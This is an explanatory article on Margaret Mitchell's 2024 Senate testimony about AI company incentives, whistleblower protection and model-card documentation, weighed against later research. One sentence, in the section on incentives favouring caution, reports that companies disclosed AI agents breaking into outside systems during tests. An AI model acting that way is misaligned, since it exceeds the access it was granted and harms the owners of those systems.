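# Margaret Mitchell's 2024 Senate testimony on industry incentives and responsible AI

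## Who is Margaret Mitchell, and why was she asked to testify?

Margaret Mitchell is an American computer scientist who studies the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) can cause and how developers might avoid them. On 17 September 2024 she testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, at a hearing on insiders' accounts of safety at AI companies. She argued that these companies reward employees for launching products, features or other finished artifacts, but give them little credit for preventing harm. She said the government should pay for the research that companies neglect and require them to document what they build.

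Mitchell's argument rests partly on her own career, which takes up the opening pages of her written statement, *Oversight of AI* (2024). Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) records what Mitchell and the other witnesses said at the hearing.

### From captions to ethics

Mitchell earned her doctorate in natural language generation, the branch of computing that gets machines to produce sentences, and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in 2013, when neural networks were just becoming practical. A neural network is one kind of model, a program that is fitted to examples rather than written out as rules. An automatic procedure adjusts a large set of numbers inside the program until its output fits the examples, which are called its training data.

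At Microsoft, she helped connect computer vision with language. *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2014), which she co-wrote, describes a system that captioned photographs in three stages. Detectors first identified which of the 1,000 most common words in the training captions probably applied to the picture. A language model trained on more than 400,000 human-written captions then combined those words into candidate sentences. The last stage ranked the candidates, partly by how well each matched the image. Human judges rated the system's caption as good as or better than a person's 34% of the time. Mitchell told the senators that this kind of work let a phone describe a scene to someone who is blind.

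Such systems needed a great deal of data and computing power. Mitchell recalled a secret cluster of eight graphics processors in a nearby closet. She and her colleagues drew their data from blog posts, social media conversations and online photo albums. Fang and colleagues saw an advantage in captions because people mention only what they find worth mentioning, so a model learns what is salient as well as what is present. This selectivity can also mislead a model when the people who supply the examples mostly record good days.

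In 2015, Mitchell gave her system a series of photographs of a massive explosion from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and the system commented on how great it was. The pictures were of the Buncefield fire, a fuel-air explosion at an English oil storage terminal that injured dozens of people. Mitchell blamed a bias towards positive sentiment in the training data. She had probably described the same episode earlier, in her 2018 TED talk *How we can build AI to help humans, not hurt us*, though in that version the pictures showed a burning house and the system called them "spectacular". She explained in the talk that people tend to share happy pictures and hardly anyone posts a selfie from a funeral.

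She did not name the system in her testimony, but a Microsoft project from the same period makes the explanation plausible. For *Visual Storytelling* (2016), Huang, Ferraro and colleagues, with Mitchell as the last-listed author, collected 10,117 Flickr albums and paid people to write stories about them. Beaches were the most frequent subject, with 684 albums, followed by amusement parks. Parties and birthdays were also in the top five, though 350 albums came under "breaking up". "Great" and "time" were among the words most typical of the stories, and one system trained on them wrote that a family "had a great time on the beach". A model trained on these stories is likely to sound enthusiastic about almost any album.

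Mitchell described one output and suggested a plausible cause, but she reported no test of it, such as retraining the system on gloomier albums to see whether the comment changed. Huang and colleagues attributed another fault of their software, its bland and repetitive descriptions, to the training method, so the data may not fully explain the Buncefield comment either. Her lesson was in any case about the people developing AI, who, she wrote, were overlooking the connection between what they built and the harm it could do once it was in use.

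She moved to Google in 2016 to work on that connection. She began by studying biases in data and found that collecting more data tended to reproduce them. She then founded a team named Ethical AI, with what she called the "kindness and support" of Google executives, and hired Timnit Gebru to lead it with her. Gebru, a computer scientist, had helped create the organisation Black in AI, according to the March 2021 New York Times article *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist*. Mitchell had drawn notice in 2016 when she told Bloomberg that AI had a "sea of dudes" problem, and that she had worked with hundreds of men and about ten women over five years.

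The team's position was never very secure. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Mitchell was about to quit two months after Gebru joined, and that the group nearly fell apart before it grew to about 12 people. During these years, Mitchell formed her view of how promotions discourage caution. She and her colleagues also introduced the model card, a short document describing a model's intended use, its limits and its measured performance for different groups.

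### How her time at Google ended

In 2020 Mitchell and Gebru were working on a paper about large language models, the kind of system that now runs chatbots. The paper lists how quickly these models grew, from BERT in 2019, with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 16 gigabytes of training text, to Switch-C in 2021, with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. In the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether anyone had thought enough about the risks of building ever larger models.

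Bender and colleagues argued that training takes energy and money, and that the environmental damage falls hardest on the communities least likely to benefit. Text from the internet over-represents dominant viewpoints, they wrote, and a dataset can become so large that nobody can say what is in it, a condition they called "documentation debt". They also argued that the models manipulate the form of language without understanding it. Because readers still find meaning in the output, a model that has picked up abusive or prejudiced patterns can mislead or demean people. They recommended budgeting for documentation from the start, keeping datasets small enough to document, and examining a planned system before building it. The published version lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether".

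Accounts of what followed partly differ. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reported that the paper had passed Google's internal review and been submitted to a conference when, in November 2020, an executive ordered Gebru to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the work and set up a more open process; otherwise, she would leave after a transition period. She also emailed colleagues, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Google rejected the offer and ended her employment immediately. Gebru says Google fired her, but Google maintains that she resigned. Jeff Dean, the company's head of research, called the paper subpar and said its authors had not followed the approval process. Simonite found that many AI researchers who read the paper thought it neither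 controversial nor especially remarkable.

Mitchell believed racism and sexism had played a part in Gebru's removal. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she had kept notes on allegedly discriminatory incidents in her corporate email, and she wrote a script to extract them. Google suspended her in January 2021, saying she had set off an internal security system. It dismissed her on 19 February for what it said were multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including "exfiltration of confidential, business-sensitive documents".

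In a February 2024 opinion piece for TIME, Mitchell wrote that Google "fired me and my co-lead following our report". Many people had attributed that decision to systemic discrimination and a preference for reckless speed, and she added drily that it was possible she strongly agreed. Her account and Google's are both compatible with a sequence in which the quarrel over the paper led to Gebru's removal, which prompted Mitchell to gather her notes, and Google then dismissed Mitchell for the way she gathered them. The accounts differ on Google's real motive, and nothing either side has said publicly settles that.

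Later in 2021 she joined Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share. She is a researcher and chief ethics scientist there, and she told the Senate that it was the first employer to let her study how AI connects to policy.

Mitchell did not mention her dismissal in her written statement or her spoken testimony. The statement goes straight from her work at Google to "I have since continued my work", and cites the *Stochastic Parrots* paper only as an example of good practice. Its list of her articles links to the TIME piece, which mentions the dismissal. At the hearing, she came closest to the subject when she described, in general terms, an employee who considers reporting a company and might lose her job with no money for a lawyer.

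Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that all the witnesses had left AI companies out of concern about their commitment to safety. Mitchell did not correct him, though the description fits her poorly. Google dismissed her for a reason that appeared unrelated to safety, and her own explanation gives discrimination at least as much weight as haste. Her history gives her first-hand knowledge of what can happen to ethics staff in a large company, but also a grievance against the company she knows best, and both are relevant when weighing her testimony.

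### The hearing

The Senate Judiciary Committee wanted Mitchell as an insider for its session "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Its *Oversight of AI* (2024) page lists her as a former staff research scientist at Google AI and does not mention her employer, Hugging Face. Blumenthal introduced her by praising model cards, which he described as common across the industry by then, and noted that she was appearing in a personal capacity. This mattered later, when a fellow witness criticised Hugging Face for still hosting versions of an image generator whose training data had included child sexual abuse material. He said he did not expect her to answer for the company. She replied that she had not known and would like to follow up.

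The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. Its members included Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the ranking member, or senior Republican. Blumenthal feared a repeat of social media, where Congress had done "too little too late". Hawley said the executives who had earlier promised the subcommittee wonderful things from AI always seemed to have a large financial interest in saying so, and he wanted to check their promises against the accounts of people who had worked inside the companies.

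The two senators had also drafted a framework that would make companies developing high-risk AI obtain a licence and meet transparency requirements, and would create an independent body to oversee them. It included rules on watermarking and on telling people when AI is in use, and it would let courts hold companies liable when their products breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harm. The framework was still a set of principles, but Blumenthal told the witnesses he hoped to have the text of a bill very shortly.

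Three other people testified, and their worries ranged more widely than hers.

- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023. She warned that leading companies were seriously trying to build AI as capable as a human being, under commercial pressure and without a good science of safety, and that Congress could not afford to wait and see.
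- William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI on techniques for controlling AI systems and resigned in February 2024. He said that the company had repeatedly put speed of deployment ahead of rigorous testing.
- David Evan Harris had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent Meta from 2018 to 2023. He told the senators that voluntary self-regulation does not work, and asked for laws that say "shall" where companies prefer "may".

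Their different fears led to much the same requests. *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an observer's account of the hearing published by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, identifies three that kept recurring: protection for whistleblowers (employees who report harmful or unlawful conduct), research and training, and independent oversight with standard reporting. Mitchell supported all three. Her particular contribution was a researcher's list of the work the industry was leaving undone.

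### Four gaps and two remedies

Mitchell named four gaps in the way companies develop AI.

1. How a model's inputs affect its outputs. Developers have no standard practice for measuring what is in their training data, and no mature science that would tell them how a given change in the data will change the model's behaviour.
2. Measurement of data, models and systems. In AI research "the model is king", she wrote, and the data gets very little attention. She also wanted developers to report a system's performance separately for each group or context, a practice known as disaggregated evaluation, because one average can hide a failure. A developer of a cancer detector who wants to protect women, for example, might look first at how many of the women who have cancer it catches.
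3. Due diligence and foresight. Foresight is her word for working out, before anyone builds or releases a system, who will use it, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. Due diligence is the research a company does to decide whether and how to go ahead. She supplied a chart for the purpose, which sets users and other affected people, intended and unintended, against the contexts in which they might meet the system.
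4. Transparency, from the preparation of the data through training and evaluation to deployment. She did not mean that companies must publish everything. They could show sensitive material to accredited outsiders under a confidentiality agreement.

She wrote that neither industry nor universities had made significant advances on the first two voluntarily, or put due diligence and foresight into practice. She specialised in transparency, and said this was part of the reason she was invited.

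She mainly recommended public funding and a legal duty to document systems and disclose the results. The funding would go to research grants and to agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that develops technical standards. She wanted it spent on measuring how training data shapes behaviour, on tests that draw on knowledge of society, on protecting private information and preventing non-consensual intimate images, and on datasets whose contributors have consented and, where appropriate, been paid. She also called for stronger support for whistleblowers.

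Mitchell cautioned, in making these suggestions, that she was not a regulator and did not fully know the law. Her list overlaps with the Blumenthal–Hawley framework on transparency and disclosing the use of AI. She hoped regulation would give people a remedy when AI harms them, but did not say how. She did not ask for licences. She suggested requiring developers to show certain results, such as fair performance across protected groups, rather than dictating what they must do.

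## Do company incentives work against safety and ethics, as she said?

Mitchell attributed the neglect of safety and ethics largely to how technology companies reward their staff. At Google, Mitchell wrote, promotions and raises pushed people to launch as much as possible without considering other perspectives or the technology's effects. Employees who spend their time anticipating problems have no launch to show for it, and if they prevent those problems, "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist".

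She took the argument further at the hearing, when Blumenthal asked whether companies reward employees for better safety features or for racing to market. According to Hendrix's transcript, she answered that people who focus on safety or ethics are promoted more slowly than their peers, so fewer of them become leaders. Because leaders set a company's norms, the people most concerned about harm stay at levels where they cannot change much. She had already told Blumenthal that it helps companies to have responsible AI teams "so that they can tell senators that they have them", but that those teams are usually "left out of the room" when companies make critical decisions about developing the technology.

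Her evidence for these steps varies. She saw for herself how Google rewarded launches. Her belief that other large companies had the same problem came from talking to friends across the industry. She presented the slower promotions and the exclusion from decisions as general facts, with no figures or named cases, so it is unclear how much she had seen herself and how much she had heard from others. The last step, from slow promotion to norms that never change, is her inference.

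An invented example shows why even a fair-minded manager might fail to reward this work. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing a scandal at launch, and good safety work would cut that to 2%. If a scandal costs $100 million, the work saves the company $8 million on average. But the manager sees only whether a scandal happened, and a launch without one is 98% likely if the work was good and 90% likely if it achieved nothing. If she starts out 50% confident that the safety team does good work, one quiet launch should raise her confidence only to about 52%, and she would need 26 in a row to reach 90%. A single scandal would lower it from 50% to about 17%. The engineer who built the product, by contrast, can show her the result on launch day.

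This reasoning holds only while managers judge safety staff by what happens after a launch. If managers also count results from before the launch, such as flaws found in testing, safety staff can show achievements as other employees do. Mitchell introduced model cards partly so that ethical work would count as a launch.

### What the other witnesses saw

Harris told a similar story from Facebook. Soon after he joined its civic integrity team, a friend of a friend told him that the work sounded interesting, but that people on such teams never had anything to put in their performance reviews. Harris heard versions of this throughout his time in the industry. He had also heard of staff having to show that their work had reduced the number of public-relations emergencies, and he asked how anyone could do that. Mitchell answered Blumenthal's question after Harris and began by agreeing with him,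 but her line about headlines was already in her written statement.

Saunders and Toner described a different pressure. Saunders said OpenAI would tell customers that a product would ship by a certain date before deciding how much safety work to do, and was reluctant to tighten security in ways that might slow its researchers. In *Written Testimony*, Saunders (2024) said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

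Toner said that profit and "unrelenting market pressure" were the main influences on companies' decisions. She gave two examples from public reporting. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a safety board that it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI had later launched its GPT-4o voice assistant the day before a competing Google event, and people inside the company worried that it had not fully carried out its safety commitments. When Hawley read out Sam Altman's assurances to the Senate about OpenAI's testing, Toner said they could be an accurate description of the company's activities, but she had doubts about how much testing was enough and who decided.

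Mitchell and Harris described a failure of measurement that costs a company money and harms the public. The company could in principle correct it by changing what it counts. Competition is harder for one company to fix. Harris recalled that in 2018 Facebook cut back on viral videos in favour of posts from friends and family. TikTok offered that kind of video instead, and Facebook and Instagram later showed users much the same thing to win them back. If competition is the main problem, better promotion criteria will not solve it, and companies will need rules that also bind their rivals. Toner said that people in several companies had asked for such rules as a way of slowing down.

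### What researchers have found inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams, and evaluations that had to fit timelines and budgets set by the product teams, much as Saunders had said of OpenAI. Some said colleagues avoided responsible AI work and chose better-resourced projects, which fits Harris's anecdote.

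The count shows how often the complaint appears in the literature, but not what share of companies or employees it applies to. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, while only two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to be interviewed about responsible AI may care about it more than their colleagues do. However, five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they are not a group of outsiders hostile to the industry.

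The review also complicates the last step of Mitchell's argument. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which responsible AI practitioners who had reached middle and senior management still often directed hiring towards product and model development. Promoting more practitioners may not change a company's norms if they then face the same pressures as previous leaders.

A study of product managers bears more directly on promotion. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them in the United States about using generative AI at work or building it into products. One, called Jae in the paper, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae also complained about companies that stop people from shipping without telling them how to proceed, which leaves employees without a promotion and doesn't make the product safer.

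Smith and colleagues then surveyed 303 people in product roles. When asked what made it hard to use generative AI responsibly, 37% chose a lack of incentives, 39% a lack of training, and 46% a lack of resources and tools. In addition, 77% said it was unclear what responsibility looked like. These results give Mitchell's explanation some support, but many of these people would not have known what to do even if their employers had rewarded responsible use.

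The researchers also compared workplaces using logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome vary with other factors, and adjusted for industry and company size. Where respondents reported that leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that they had adopted a given practice were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high, depending on the practice. Clear incentives were associated with adopting six of the eight practices, including audits, bias testing and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). They had no statistically significant association with the other two, protecting private data and building in transparency, which an individual can do with few resources.

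Odds ratios seem larger than the differences in probability they describe. An odds ratio of 4, for example, raises a 20% chance to 50%, which is two and a half times as likely. Each respondent reported both their workplace conditions and their own conduct, so people who do a lot of testing may simply think better of their leaders. Only about a fifth worked in information technology. Google funded the study, but that does not seem to have softened its findings.

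Engineers tend to see product managers as the people who decide whether a product ships, but Smith and colleagues found that product managers mostly thought ethical decisions belonged to those above them. This supports Mitchell's view that it matters who reaches the top.

Most research on responsible AI concerns people who already care about it, but Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied those who do not in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*. In 2023, they spent about 22 hours observing and talking to staff at one technology organisation that had a governance team, training, templates and personal coaching. Its data scientists mostly ignored these resources. One skipped the fairness section of a form, and one team filled in its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When asked about a project's possible risks, another data scientist immediately replied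 that there were none.

The researchers thought these employees saw the subject as irrelevant to their work. They then tested a remedy on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not advocates of responsible AI. Each looked for possible harms in their own project, first unaided and then with the help of fictional stories about harm it might cause. Some read ordinary stories, and others read vivid and surprising ones. In one vivid story, maintenance software gives low priority to a lift used only by one disabled employee, and the lift eventually traps him for hours.

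| | Ordinary stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent, unaided | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms found, unaided | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms found, with stories | 1.31 | 2.31 |

The vivid stories got people's attention before anything had gone wrong, much as bad headlines do afterward, without any change in how their employers rewarded them. But this was a paid session of about an hour, with no launch date to meet. Nahar and colleagues cannot say whether the effect would last. Three of the seven researchers also worked on the larger review, so the study and the review are not entirely independent.

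None of this research compares the promotion rates of safety staff with those of their peers, which would test Mitchell's most specific claim. A company could make that comparison using its own personnel records.

### When incentives favour caution

Mitchell's account may also be partly out of date. Deng and colleagues found that before 2023 responsible AI work mostly depended on individual advocates, whereas later studies describe dedicated engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, along with routine fairness testing. Some companies also judge employees' performance partly on good documentation. This gives careful employees something to show at a review, which weakens the incentive against careful work where Mitchell thought it was strongest.

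Companies sometimes have financial reasons not to rush. Practitioners told researchers that they won support for responsible AI work by pointing to the company's reputation, the cost of future lawsuits or regulation. In two studies, work on making models explainable gained support once customers showed they wanted it. Deng and colleagues add that companies sometimes adopt responsible AI practices mainly for publicity, and that start-ups find it especially hard to spare the time.

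The most striking recent counter-example came in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to slow their development of AI and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Companies under intense competitive pressure can evidently hold back. But that same month, a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic went viral, and companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Because the pause came after bad headlines, it does not contradict Mitchell's complaint that the industry runs on "rapid hindsight".

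Mitchell's evidence is limited because her time at Google ended in February 2021, before ChatGPT and before most of the formal roles that Deng and colleagues describe. The choice of witnesses also limits the evidence. All four were critics, and no company testified to dispute their accounts or to give an example of a safety specialist whose career had flourished. Only Saunders had been a technical employee at a leading AI laboratory after ChatGPT's release. Research adds little about this later period, because few of the 161 studies deal with generative AI, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

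On balance, the evidence supports Mitchell's claim that companies tend to reward launches and give responsible AI work too little time and staff. The evidence that this holds back individual careers is much weaker. The growth of formal duties suggests that companies can change the pattern if their leaders want to.

### Whistleblowing and the law

An employee who cannot influence a decision from inside can try to report it. Mitchell told the senators that she had to teach herself when this would count as whistleblowing and when it would break a confidentiality agreement. She described the choice as "you and you alone against a company" with plenty of money and lawyers ready to exploit the smallest mistake. She wanted an agency that employees could call with a hypothetical question, and suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff.

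Her sharpest objection was to whistleblower law. Most American employees work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason. She wrote that this makes it "trivial" for a company to punish a whistleblower and give another explanation, and that, as far as she could understand, existing protections were therefore "virtually meaningless".

Toner also noted that many worrying practices in AI break no law, so an employee who reports them may have no protection. Saunders had attached to his testimony a June 2024 open letter making the same point, signed by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had also required departing staff to give up their equity unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers, risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026),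 in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI dropped the requirement after press coverage.

Sayidali and colleagues also describe a case that shows how hard retaliation is to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing alone is not enough to establish which account is right, and other employees at the company have no better way to tell.

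Federal law has changed little since the hearing. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would address Toner's point by covering reports of serious dangers to the public as well as breaches of the law. But Sayidali and colleagues still discussed federal protection as a proposal in August 2026. Lau and colleagues report that wider efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress the following month.

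California has gone further with SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. The law, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. It also addresses disguised retaliation. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her without the report. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

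Few people qualify, however. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic danger is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. To take Mitchell's example, an engineer who finds that a cancer detector works badly for women would probably have to rely on some other law.

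The European Union comes closest to meeting her objection. Its AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, courts presume the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. This removes much of the advantage Mitchell said companies have, but the report must still concern a breach of the law, and someone employed in California would probably have to fight her dismissal under American rules.

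## Can required documentation change how AI is built?

Google rewarded launches, so Mitchell gave careful staff something to launch. She had been urging developers to think through who would use a system and to compare how well it worked for different groups. She and her colleagues turned both practices into a document that a team could release alongside its model. The document gave its writers something to show for their effort, and they could hardly write it without doing some of the thinking. In 2024 she asked Congress to require this kind of documentation, at least for large systems.

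### What goes into a model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a one- to two-page record with nine parts. The first two cover details of the model and its developer, and the model's intended and unsuitable uses. The next two cover factors that might affect performance, such as a person's age, the type of camera or the lighting, and the measures used to test the model. The other five cover the evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats.

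The results are the most important part of the documentation. Suppose a hospital tests a cancer detector on 100 women and 100 men who have the disease, and it finds 70 of the women's cancers and 94 of the men's. Its recall, the share of real cases it catches, is 82% overall. You can't tell from that figure that the detector misses 30 women and only six men.

Mitchell and colleagues also wanted developers to report results for combinations of groups, such as Black women. They cited a failed 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white, and the factory workers were men. Similarly, a model can fail Black women even if its results for women and for Black people both look acceptable. Results for smaller groups are less certain,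 though. If the hospital had tested the detector on only ten women with cancer and it had caught seven of the cancers, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

One of the paper's two sample cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its reports of a smile were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, and Mitchell and colleagues suggested that further training on pictures of older men might help. The other card compares two versions of a tool that scores how offensive a comment is. The first version handled comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" badly, and a later one did much better. Users had already noticed the problem, so the card recorded a repair it had not prompted. Mitchell and colleagues argued only that routine cards might help teams find such faults sooner.

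In her written statement, Mitchell asked legislators to require measures that suit the task rather than "accuracy", which in machine learning means the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose the hospital screens 10,000 people, including the same 200 with cancer, and the detector misses 36 cases and raises 200 false alarms. It would be 97.6% accurate, while a program that told everyone they were healthy would be 98% accurate and never find a cancer.

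People may disagree about which error rates matter most. An agency running a surveillance system may care most about not missing a suspect, while the people under surveillance may care most about not being wrongly flagged. Mitchell and colleagues recommended that developers publish all the error rates and explain which ones they prioritized.

### The foresight chart

Developers can test only for the people and situations they have thought of, and Mitchell's chart is meant to help them think of more. Its columns list the people, including unintended users, both malicious ones and ones the developers overlooked. Its rows list intended contexts, where the technology is likely to be beneficial; unintended contexts, where it is likely to cause problems; and out-of-scope contexts, where it won't work.

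Mitchell applied the chart to Gemini, Google's AI system, in her TIME article. In February 2024, users had found that Gemini's image generator was reluctant to depict white people and would produce racially diverse Nazis. The version below combines cases she discussed with invented ones.

| Context | Intended users | Unintended users | Intended people affected | Unintended people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
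| Intended | A designer wants a varied group of doctors for a poster | A child borrows a parent's account for homework | People who see the poster | Photographers whose pictures trained the model |
| Unintended | A teacher asks for German soldiers of 1943 and gets a racially diverse group | Someone requests sexual images of a celebrity | Pupils who take the soldiers for history | The celebrity |
| Out of scope | A historian wants to know what a lost portrait looked like | A detective wants the face of an unknown suspect | The historian's readers | Someone who happens to resemble the picture |

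The teacher's request is legitimate. It belongs in the second row only because Google apparently had not planned for it. Mitchell argued that developers who thought of it in time could have moved it to the first row. They might have had the system work out whether a user wanted a historical picture or a varied one. She credited the developers with foreseeing a different fault, the tendency of image generators to show mostly white people.

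Mitchell inferred Gemini's design from the images it produced, three years after she left Google, and she said she was guessing that the people best at foreseeing uses had lacked influence. She also filled in the chart after everyone knew what had gone wrong. Gemini therefore illustrates the method but can't show that it would have worked. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, vivid stories helped practitioners find more possible harms in their own projects, which offers some indirect support for the method.

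### What she wanted the law to require

Apart from research funding and help for whistleblowers, Mitchell's main proposals were these:

- Developers of large deployed systems would document their research into foreseeable harms before they started building, and keep records that an auditor could check.
- They would evaluate their systems in a way that demonstrates fair treatment of protected groups.
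- Accredited outsiders would see in confidence whatever could not be public. Auditors could check training data, testing and the system's behaviour behind closed doors, much as financial auditors do.
- Companies that deploy AI, and the platforms where its output circulates, would tell people when media is AI-generated.
- Creators would have stronger rights over their work, including credit and payment, and people harmed by AI would have some form of recourse.

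Mitchell left much of the detail to legislators, including how large a system must be for the requirements to apply, who accredits the outsiders, and what happens to a company that refuses to comply.

Mitchell was clearer about why rules should specify results rather than methods. Developers who have to demonstrate fair performance before deploying a system will keep working on it, and perhaps invent new methods, until they can. This argument assumes that somebody can stop them from deploying it until then. Mitchell did not ask for licences, so it is not obvious who that would be.

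Mitchell gave the senators two examples, according to Hendrix's transcript. The first was privacy. People had once thought it impossible to guarantee privacy mathematically, she said, but researchers with that goal found a way. She was probably referring to differential privacy, which adds random noise to a calculation so that its result reveals little about any one person. Formally, take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. For any set of results S, the method M must satisfy

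Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller value of ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing someone's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11.

The example supports half of her case. A clear goal did lead to an invention, but computer scientists set that goal themselves and published the definition in 2006, without a law requiring them to meet it. The guarantee also makes it harder to report results for small groups, because noise that barely affects a count of 10,000 people can ruin a count of 20. Mitchell's appendix warns that the usual method of protecting privacy, deleting personal details from data, does not work well. Email addresses are easy to spot, but a medical record number may look like a date or a page number. A rule that companies must "show privacy" would have to specify which kind of protection counts.

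Her second example was a ban on inferring people's gender, which could prevent a developer from certifying that a model does not discriminate by gender. With the cancer detector, for example, the hospital cannot discover the gap between 70% and 94% without knowing which patients are women. A developer can often avoid this problem by asking people to state their own gender, and her 2018 paper recommended using such self-identified labels where possible.

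### How much companies disclose

Model cards spread widely without any law, but many omitted the parts Mitchell cared about most. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About three-quarters of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% covered limitations and 15.4% covered evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, these figures rose to 39% and 47%. Evaluations tended to give a single figure for the whole test set, a practice model cards were meant to replace.

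Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good model card attracts users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards, in two batches, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in the second batch, while the 26 in the first did no better than a comparison group, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. If the larger effect is real, developers have a commercial reason to write cards. But the experiment measured the popularity of finished models, so it cannot show whether writing cards changes how developers build them.

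More recent model cards mention relevant subjects more often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face and found that about 60% addressed bias and fairness and 65% addressed safety evaluation, though often superficially. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings, which makes the cards hard to compare. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, concludes that developers increasingly acknowledge bias but describe their tests too vaguely for readers to compare systems. It also says that documentation standards rarely require results for combinations of groups, or a check on whether a model refuses some people's requests more than others'.

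The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, on 100 questions about data, computing power, testing and use. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the questions had changed, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they once published. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI noted that Meta's score had dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

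Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They usually published test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a reader cannot tell how much of a high score is due to the model having seen the questions before.

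IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford University (2025) reported that only IBM gave outside parties such as auditors access to its training data, so what Mitchell proposed is commercially possible for at least one developer. The top three companies, including IBM, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues concluded that disclosure depended mostly on how much a company prioritized it, and they did not expect market forces to improve it in many of the weakest areas, which strengthens the case for a legal duty.

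Any such duty needs a careful list of questions, however, because a company can look open or secretive depending on which questions are included. Mamirov and colleagues used AI models to grade documentation against a list weighted towards safety, and gave xAI a score of about 80% in December 2025.

### Paperwork, cost and flattery

Critics can object that companies will fill in the forms and carry on as before. Nahar and colleagues saw a team do this, completing its templates afterwards to satisfy clients. Mitchell replied that developers who must list the contexts of use have to think about them, and will then build with that knowledge. This is plausible only if they write the list early enough to act on it, which makes documentation before development her most important proposal. It is also the hardest to verify, because a company could write the analysis later and present it as the original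 reasoning.

The burden on companies is a more manageable objection. Mamirov and colleagues note that thorough documentation takes dedicated staff and may expose trade secrets. Mitchell would require documentation only for large systems and let companies disclose sensitive material in confidence. The Hugging Face employee needed about 40 minutes to write each card. Finding suitable test data for each group and running the tests could take far longer, and a small company would struggle with that work.

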